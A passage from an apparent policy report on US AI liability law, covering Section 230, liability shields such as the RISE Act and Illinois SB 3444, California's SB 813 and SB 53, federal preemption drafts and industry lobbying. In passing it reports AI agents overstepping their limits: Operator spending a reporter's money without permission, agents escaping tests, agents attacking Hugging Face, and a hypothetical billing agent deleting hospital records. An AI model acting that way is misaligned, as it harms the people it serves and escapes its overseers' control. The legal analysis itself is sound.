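The Ninth Circuit also weakened the protection in August 2026, when it held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must now usually wait until the end to appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the provision's main value was to end bad cases quickly. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*,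 warns of long and costly lawsuits for both large and small services. This is a serious concern for a small website that could not afford a lawsuit even if it would win, but much less of one for a large AI developer.

Congress could settle the matter. Senator Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and the March 2026 draft would repeal all of it two years after enactment. Either change would probably confirm existing law for most of what agents do.

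### The case for conditional protection

The best argument for limiting liability is that an industry may otherwise stop making something valuable. Vaccines are strong evidence because manufacturers left the market. Nuclear power is weaker evidence, since nobody knows whether companies would have built reactors without the cap on liability. AI developers have kept releasing models as lawsuits against them multiplied, so the argument has little support in AI yet. It may apply better to small companies, which could fail after one large judgment, or to uses such as medicine, where a single mistake is expensive.

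Certainty helps even if nobody leaves the market, because a developer that knows its maximum liability can set prices and buy insurance more easily. But the hospital pays for that certainty. With a $1 million cap, it bears at least $8.5 million of its $10 million loss, even after collecting from the billing company.

Legislatures can also offer developers protection from liability in exchange for information they might otherwise withhold. Haykel argues that developers with immunity would have strong reasons to open their safety practices to auditors. Two proposals from 2025, California's SB 813 and the federal RISE Act, rely on this kind of exchange.

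But a legislature may be able to get the information without limiting liability to injured people. American aviation regulators generally do not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential safety programme, but an injured passenger can still sue. The vaccine act also required manufacturers to report problems, and a legislature can impose such duties without offering anything in return.

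Haykel raises further objections to safe harbours. Private auditors that need developers as clients may compete by being lenient. An audit may be out of date within weeks, and a state official may lack the expertise to notice. Because participation is voluntary, the most dangerous developers may stay out. OpenAI cleared its early agent Operator for limited release, and the agent then ignored its own safeguards and spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. If a leading developer can misjudge its own agent, an auditor can too, so an auditor's certificate is weak grounds for taking away a victim's claim.

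Narrower protection would avoid some of these problems. Haykel describes an option that would give certified developers immunity only from claims by the parties who contract with them. The billing company could not sue the developer, but the hospital could still recover its $10 million. This is easier to justify than general immunity, because the billing company chose the agent and could have bargained over the terms, while the hospital had no say in the contract.

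A legislature could also require developers to pay into a fund before they receive protection. Haykel warns that nobody has enough data yet on accidents involving agents to set the contributions, that careful developers may refuse to subsidise careless ones, and that a fund may make all developers less careful. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund reduces the last problem because it can pay victims when the polluter does not, then recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could pay the hospital within months and leave the developer liable for the $10 million.

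## What AI statutes and bills do to liability

Several American bills would bar lawsuits against AI developers, but the best-known AI laws that states have enacted since 2024 do not. California came closest, with a bill that originally shielded certified developers, but the shield was removed before the governor signed it. Whether AI-specific statutes mainly create exemptions therefore depends partly on whether one counts enacted laws or proposals, and partly on how one treats laws that only the government can enforce.

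### Two bills that would bar lawsuits

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025), which covers AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for such a product's errors if the developer had published two documents before releasing it. One is a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the product and what its limits are. The other contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users. The developer would also have to explain the product's known limitations to professionals and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the product to fail.

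The immunity would bar ordinary negligence claims, because the bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI agent to work out a dose, checks the answer as carefully as a good doctor would, and misses an error that costs the patient $2 million. The doctor has not been negligent. Under ordinary law, the patient could recover the $2 million from the developer by proving that careless testing had let the error through. Under the RISE Act, the patient would recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

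Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals keep their duty to check what an AI system tells them. Both statements are true. The hospital whose billing agent deleted its records could still sue the developer, because a billing company is not a licensed professional. The bill also defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using AI, so a developer might lose the immunity if its agent acted unsupervised. But if a professional met the duty of care, that duty gives a harmed client no claim.

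AIP's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), deals with much larger harms. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must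 result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

The second category describes an AI agent running out of control, and here the threshold can free a developer from liability because its agent did more damage. If a careless developer's agent attacked a power company and did $900 million of property damage, the developer would owe $900 million under ordinary negligence law, but if the damage were $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing as long as it met the bill's conditions. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act instead uses similar thresholds to impose strict liability.

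The conditions are also easy to meet. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The developer would write the protocol itself, and nobody would have to check whether it was adequate. Neither document would be required if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

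A developer that knew its agents kept escaping from tests and did nothing might count as reckless and lose the shield. The shield also might not block claims by people injured outside Illinois, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), or SB 3590, was introduced the day after SB 3444 and takes the opposite approach. It sets out product liability claims against AI developers for defective design, poor warnings and broken promises. The legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, which imposes safety duties on large developers.

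### How California's SB 813 lost its protection

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The March version would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

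The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), which analyzed that version, called the protection "near total immunity". The protection would have covered deployers and users as well as developers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also expected deployers to avoid looking for dangers, since they would be liable only for intentional misconduct, and it shared Haykel's worry about lenient certifiers.

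Business groups and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, both opposed the bill. The attorneys argued that a developer that met good safety standards did not need a special defence, because courts could already consider those standards when deciding whether the developer had been careful.

At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care. Deployers and users lost all protection. According to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Victims need such evidence anyway, so the certificate would seldom have changed the result.

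The bill stalled in committee in May 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). It returned in January 2026 without the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no protection among the new version's provisions, although its section on costs still discusses the old one. TechNet, an industry group that had also opposed the bill in 2025, objected that the new version "lacks clear incentives".

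The final text of California's SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An Assembly committee added a sentence about audits in July 2026 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

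No protection from liability survived. The table shows how each version would apply to the hospital that lost $10 million when a billing agent deleted its records. It assumes that the developer held a certificate or had passed an audit, and that the hospital can prove carelessness.

| Version of SB 813 | Protection for the developer | What the hospital can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|
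| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Nothing |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome | $10 million |
| January 2026 | None | $10 million |
| Signed in September 2026 | None, though the audit is relevant evidence | $10 million |

The sentence about audits can help either side. A clean audit might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, but one that had warned about the agent's permission to delete files would be strong evidence for the hospital. The law has therefore ended up close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

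The law does not add much liability either. Its final text does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard, or require any company to have an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the state has another year to write the requirements for auditors.

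SB 813 partly supports the argument that new AI statutes mainly create exemptions. An organisation that stood to gain from certification asked for immunity, and a legislator put it in the bill. The argument also depends on such immunity becoming law, but the legislature removed it from SB 813.

### State laws that add duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Employees, however, can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

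New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that both require incident reports within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 315 also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. These changes weakened the act but didn't create an exemption, because anyone who could sue over a careless release before the act still can.

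A few provisions of SB 53 favour companies. The law does not punish a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a victim generally cannot get one through a public-records request. Neither provision bars a negligence claim.

Individuals cannot sue under Illinois's SB 315, but someone injured by a careless developer in Illinois can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The headline of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* is accurate about SB 315, but readers could easily take it to mean that they cannot sue at all.

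The version of Colorado's AI Act passed in 2024, which Lyons criticised, would have given companies two protections, but only when the attorney general sued under the act. A company that followed the act's rules against discrimination would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk-management framework would have had a complete defence. The act preserved every other claim, so a rejected job applicant could still have sued under older discrimination law.

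Colorado postponed its 2024 act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about important automated decisions and give them a way to challenge a bad result. It imposes fewer duties than the 2024 act, but more than companies would have with no AI statute.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It would not apply to a break-in that nobody intended. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company has a defence if somebody else misused its system, or if it discovered the violation itself in certain ways, such as by testing with hostile inputs.

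Those defences apply only to violations of TRAIGA, but the act also contains a real exemption. Companies in a state testing programme can test AI systems for up to 36 months without meeting some licensing and regulatory requirements, and officials cannot punish them for breaking a rule the state has waived. An injured person can still sue for negligence, though the company might argue that the state's permission shows its testing was reasonable.

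### Federal drafts and the displacement of state law

Congress has twice taken broad limits on state AI laws out of pending bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Congress later dropped a similar provision from its annual defence bill, according to Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from groups that oppose preemption.

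The Great American AI Act is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft for comment before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). For three years it would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The sponsors' explanation, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, says it would leave in place laws of general application, common-law remedies and laws about how people use or deploy AI.

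The hospital could therefore still sue the developer for negligence. Preserving common-law remedies should also prevent a repeat of *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the catheter case. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. Those laws give victims no claims for damages, so victims would lose none. The draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

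However, the draft could stop states from adding new kinds of liability. A state statute that made frontier developers strictly liable, as the ARCH Act would, is neither common law nor a law of general application. Developers could argue that it regulates model development and is therefore unenforceable for three years. The draft would probably also end the protection in SB 3444 if Illinois ever passed it, because that bill would stop applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

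The draft's clearest exemption is for auditors. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors every six months. Under section 112 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), nobody could sue an auditor for carelessly checking a model that later caused a catastrophe. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that resulted from the auditor's wilful misconduct, so a company that lost $1 billion of property could not sue even if the auditor had been dishonest. A victim who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct, but could not demand the auditor's documents until a judge had ruled on any motion by the auditor to dismiss the case.

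The drafters borrowed their definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. They seem to have copied some of the wording by mistake, because one clause still refers to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim.

The immunity's effect on victims would be limited, because the developer would remain liable and outsiders rarely win negligence claims against auditors. It would matter most if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer. It would also remove one reason for auditors to be strict with the companies that pay them. But developers and auditors would have to keep full audit reports for at least five years, and plaintiffs could demand these in a lawsuit. The audit requirement and the immunity would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

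Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the March 2026 draft that would repeal Section 230, would add liability. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bill would create federal product liability claims that victims could bring themselves.

Anthropic's proposal is the hardest to classify. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, although a framework Anthropic published in June suggested exploring a licensing system for them. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic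 said this part was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

The bill's effect on victims will depend on the rewritten clause. Victims will keep their claims if the clause displaces only state safety rules such as SB 53, but they could lose most of those claims if it displaces state law on harm from AI models more generally.

### Counting the laws and the bills

The first table covers seven enacted state laws, including California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

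| Law | Status | New duties | Who can sue under it | Protections granted | Effect on other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports | Attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | Good-faith defence for statements about risk | Leaves victims' claims alone; limits local rules |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, then amended; takes effect January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports | Attorney general | No bar on victims' suits | Leaves victims' claims alone |
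| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits | The state, not individuals | No bar on victims' suits | Leaves victims' claims alone |
| AI Act (Colorado) | Passed 2024; narrower replacement takes effect January 2027 | Notice of automated decisions and a way to challenge them | Attorney general | The 2024 version had defences against the attorney general only | Leaves discrimination law in force |
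| TRAIGA (Texas) | In force since January 2026 | Bans on certain intentional misuses | Attorney general | 60 days to fix violations; several defences; testing programme | Waives some state rules for companies in the programme |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 2026; takes effect January 2027 | None for developers | Nobody | None | Makes audits relevant evidence |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since January 2026 | None | Victims, using existing claims | None | Removes one defence |

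The second table covers nine bills and drafts, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Status | New duties | Who could sue under it | Protections granted | Effect on other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025, then stalled | Disclosure, as a condition of immunity | Nobody | Immunity for errors in professional use | Displaces state claims |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Back in committee since May 2026 | Disclosure, as a condition of immunity | Nobody | Immunity for mass harm without intent or recklessness | Bars claims that existing law allows |
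| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Federal and state attorneys general; whistleblowers over retaliation | Immunity for auditors | Displaces state laws on model development for three years |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026; under revision | Outside evaluation | Government | High threshold for blocking a model | Overrides some state laws |
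| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Draft, March 2026 | Product liability duties, bias audits | Victims | None reported | Ends Section 230; keeps common law |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Careful design, adequate warnings | Victims and attorneys general | Courts can often dismiss deployers | Displaces only conflicting state law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Attorneys general; probably victims | None for careless developers | Widens the CFAA |
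| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Payment for harm regardless of care | Victims | None reported | Adds to existing claims |
| SB 3590 (Illinois) | Introduced February 2026 | Safe design, adequate warnings | People harmed by defective AI | Deployers liable as developers only if they modify or misuse the system | Adds product liability claims |

The totals change with the definition of an exemption.

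| What counts | Seven enacted laws | Nine bills and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' claims only | 1 adds, 6 leave alone, 0 reduce | 5 add, 3 reduce, 1 unclear |
| Victims' claims and government penalties | 5 add, 1 leaves alone, 1 mixed | 5 add, 2 reduce, 2 mixed or unclear |
| As above, but a new duty that victims cannot enforce counts as an exemption | 1 adds, 1 leaves alone, 5 exempt | 5 add, 3 reduce or exempt, 1 unclear |

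Some of these classifications are debatable. AB 316 counts as an addition although it mostly restates the law. The Great American AI Act counts as a reduction in the first row only because it gives auditors immunity, and as mixed in the second row because it also creates federal penalties. TRAIGA is mixed because it adds penalties but protects companies in its testing programme from other penalties.

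The count changes most for the seven enacted laws. None of them reduces liability if the only question is what victims can recover, but five do if a missing private right of action counts as an exemption.

If the developer of the billing agent broke its own SB 53 safety plan, the hospital could not sue under SB 53. It could still sue for negligence, though, and could use the broken plan as evidence, which leaves it slightly better off than it would be without the statute. A busy or friendly attorney general may never enforce SB 53, and a duty nobody enforces is worth little. That is a good criticism of the statute, but it does not make SB 53 an exemption, because the comparison is with a stronger law that California might have passed.

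A court might still read a ban on private suits as a sign that the legislature did not want private plaintiffs to rely on the statute at all, and refuse to let the hospital use the violation to prove negligence. The hospital would then be no worse off than it was before the statute, because none of the seven laws displaces its negligence claim.

Sixteen well-known measures cannot show what AI statutes "mainly" do. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025 alone. These sixteen are well known partly because they were contested, and fights over liability attract attention whether a bill adds liability or reduces it. Including New Jersey's chatbot bill would add another proposal that increases liability, and including Britain's Automated Vehicles Act would add an enacted law that reduces liability for some defendants and increases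 it for others.

Counting measures also gives each one equal weight. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while SB 3444 could have eliminated a judgment of more than $1 billion. One law like SB 3444 might remove more liability than dozens of reporting laws add. The liability shields that stalled may have done so because opponents warned about them, so their failure is weak evidence that legislatures would have rejected them without those warnings.

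## What the AI industry and its opponents lobby for

AI companies lobby for liability to fall on somebody else, for Congress to override state rules, or for legal protection in return for safety work. They rarely ask legislators to bar every lawsuit over AI. Investors, safety groups and injured families lobby on the same subjects, and the companies often oppose each other.

### What the companies ask for

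In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for comments on a national AI plan by proposing a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Developers that joined would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. A year later, OpenAI supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for mass harm. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic opposed the bill.

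Google told the same White House consultation that liability for each step in building and using an AI system should fall on whoever has the most control over that step. It added that developers often cannot see how deployers use their models. Assigning liability by control is reasonable when a hospital switches on a permission that the developer advised against. It would not help the developer of the billing agent that deleted a hospital's records, because that developer had granted the dangerous permission itself.

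Google also wants a special regulator for national-security and public-safety risks from the most advanced models, with more familiar harms left largely to existing law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google does accept some new rules on familiar harms. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it asks for a federal law requiring chatbots to carry disclaimers that they are not sentient.

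Anthropic generally asks for more regulation than its rivals do. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the company also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. But asking for regulation is not the same as asking for liability. The five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) cover risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development, but not compensation for victims.

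The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. That position relies on existing law and puts most of the responsibility on users. It offers little to Hugging Face, because no user told OpenAI's agents to attack the company.

The companies have agreed most on limiting states' power to regulate AI. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered that summer, though its 2026 draft bill would also override some state laws.

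### Lobbying and campaign spending

Much of the campaign money passes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Spender | Amount | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $26 million | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal disclosures |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal disclosures |
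| OpenAI | About $3 million | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal disclosures |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised in 2025 for candidates who favour light regulation | The group's announcement, January 2026 |
| Meta's super PACs | $65 million | Planned spending on state elections in 2026 | *The New York Times*, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards | Anthropic's announcement, February 2026 |

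Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, the investor who argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. The group wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

These figures are only a partial guide. The campaign figures date from months before the November elections, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI. Disclosure forms don't link payments to particular liability clauses. Lobbying also includes meetings, which cost little. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress, after Altman declined to testify at Senator Hawley's hearing on rogue agents.

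### California's SB 1047

The effect of lobbying is easier to see when an amendment matches a company's earlier letter. Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state's attorney general could seek penalties for careless practices even if no harm had occurred.

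In July 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, and courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had been careful. The next month, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, and limited penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

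A developer that broke the amended law could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The bill would have given victims no new right to sue, but it would not have affected their ordinary claims. It also would have barred developers from shifting their liability under the bill to customers by contract.

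OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed even the amended version. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the subject and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, objected that developers could be liable for what other people did with their models.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it focused on the largest models, ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. Some opponents had made similar arguments, but that does not show whether they changed his mind. The amendments are much better evidence of influence than the veto.

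SB 1047 would have added liability, and most of the industry preferred existing law. Wiener's follow-up bill in 2025, SB 53, left out the duty of reasonable care and kept mainly duties to publish and report.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

In early 2026 legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the texts and found that the six bills were more favourable to companies than Oregon's law in several ways.

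Every state bill of the six except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could include popular chatbots from Google and Meta. All six bills limited victims' ability to sue under them, and the strictest limits left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Some bills also narrowed the rules that protect children. In Hawaii, for example, certain duties would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

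Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a March hearing. Transformer infers from the similar wording that somebody coordinated the bills in some way. That inference is reasonable, but the wording does not show who wrote the shared clauses. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about Google's role. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been consistent in what it asked legislators for.

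The Chamber of Progress itself criticised the clauses on minors, arguing that companies might have to verify ages or collect more data to learn which users were children. This is a real difficulty, since a company cannot easily protect children it cannot identify. But it does not explain why a chatbot inside a search engine or a social network should be exempt from duties that apply to a separate app.

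The limits on private suits would have weakened the new duties without affecting parents' existing claims. EPIC's model text, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, takes the opposite approach and treats chatbots as products. Parents who say chatbots harmed their children also lobbied Congress for stricter safeguards. In April 2026, they wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees before a vote on Hawley's GUARD Act, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

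### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked federal bill drew its strongest criticism from people who usually share the company's stated goals. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after circulating the Great American AI Act as a draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI shared Haykel's concern that auditors would compete to be lenient.

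The most important criticism for liability concerned a provision in the draft that would stop state courts, as well as state legislatures, from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make such an order harder to obtain than it is under existing law. If so, the draft contained an exemption in the strict sense, because it would take away a power that courts have now. In a case based on catastrophic risk, it could obstruct an attorney general who wanted an injunction like the one California is seeking against OpenAI.

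Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had drafted a bill from its published ideas because policymakers asked what those ideas would look like as legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that only a few congressional offices had received the draft. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept, even if it hopes for more.

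Somebody gave the draft to *Politico*, and within days the leak led Cimino to promise to revise the clause on state law. This suggests that publicity can limit a company's influence over a text, but critics could not have objected without the leak.

Hashim reads the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from an executive branch it feared. The administration had clashed with Anthropic, so the fear may have been reasonable. But the draft would have applied to every developer, so the same protection against hostile officials would also have shielded careless companies from conscientious officials.

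### The request for antitrust relief

The companies' clearest request for an exemption concerned competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals may break it by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

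In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal trouble. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* instead describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The narrow waiver would cover safety discussions but leave an agreement to slow down exposed to lawsuits.

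According to Constantin, Sacks replied that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages and an injunction.

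Companies can lawfully ask for a waiver together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. Coordinating without one is riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could defend a shared testing standard more easily, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards, but an agreement to release fewer improvements would be hard to distinguish from the engineers' ban.

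A waiver would have removed claims by customers who pay for products that improve more slowly than they otherwise would, but not claims by people whom AI agents harm. Under a 1984 federal law, companies that register a joint research venture owe only actual damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. Congress could offer a similar rule for safety agreements instead of a full waiver, which would lower the companies' risk while keeping some protection for their customers. The request had changed no statute by the time of the lawsuit, and its main traceable effect was to give the plaintiffs evidence.

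### OpenAI's call for more duties

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The extension would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two explanations from Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems. He said that the costs could form a "moat" around established companies and that the safeguards might be necessary, and that both could be true.

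The theory that large AI companies support regulation as a moat against smaller rivals has some support in OpenAI's statements. In 2025 the company warned California Governor Gavin Newsom about the cost of compliance, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." By August 2026 it was already paying for stronger security, which it said had caused great cost and delay. A legal duty to strengthen security would make its rivals bear similar costs.

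But if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, they would fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic rather than on start-ups, and would do little to protect OpenAI from competition. Kimura's argument would be stronger if California later lowered the threshold.

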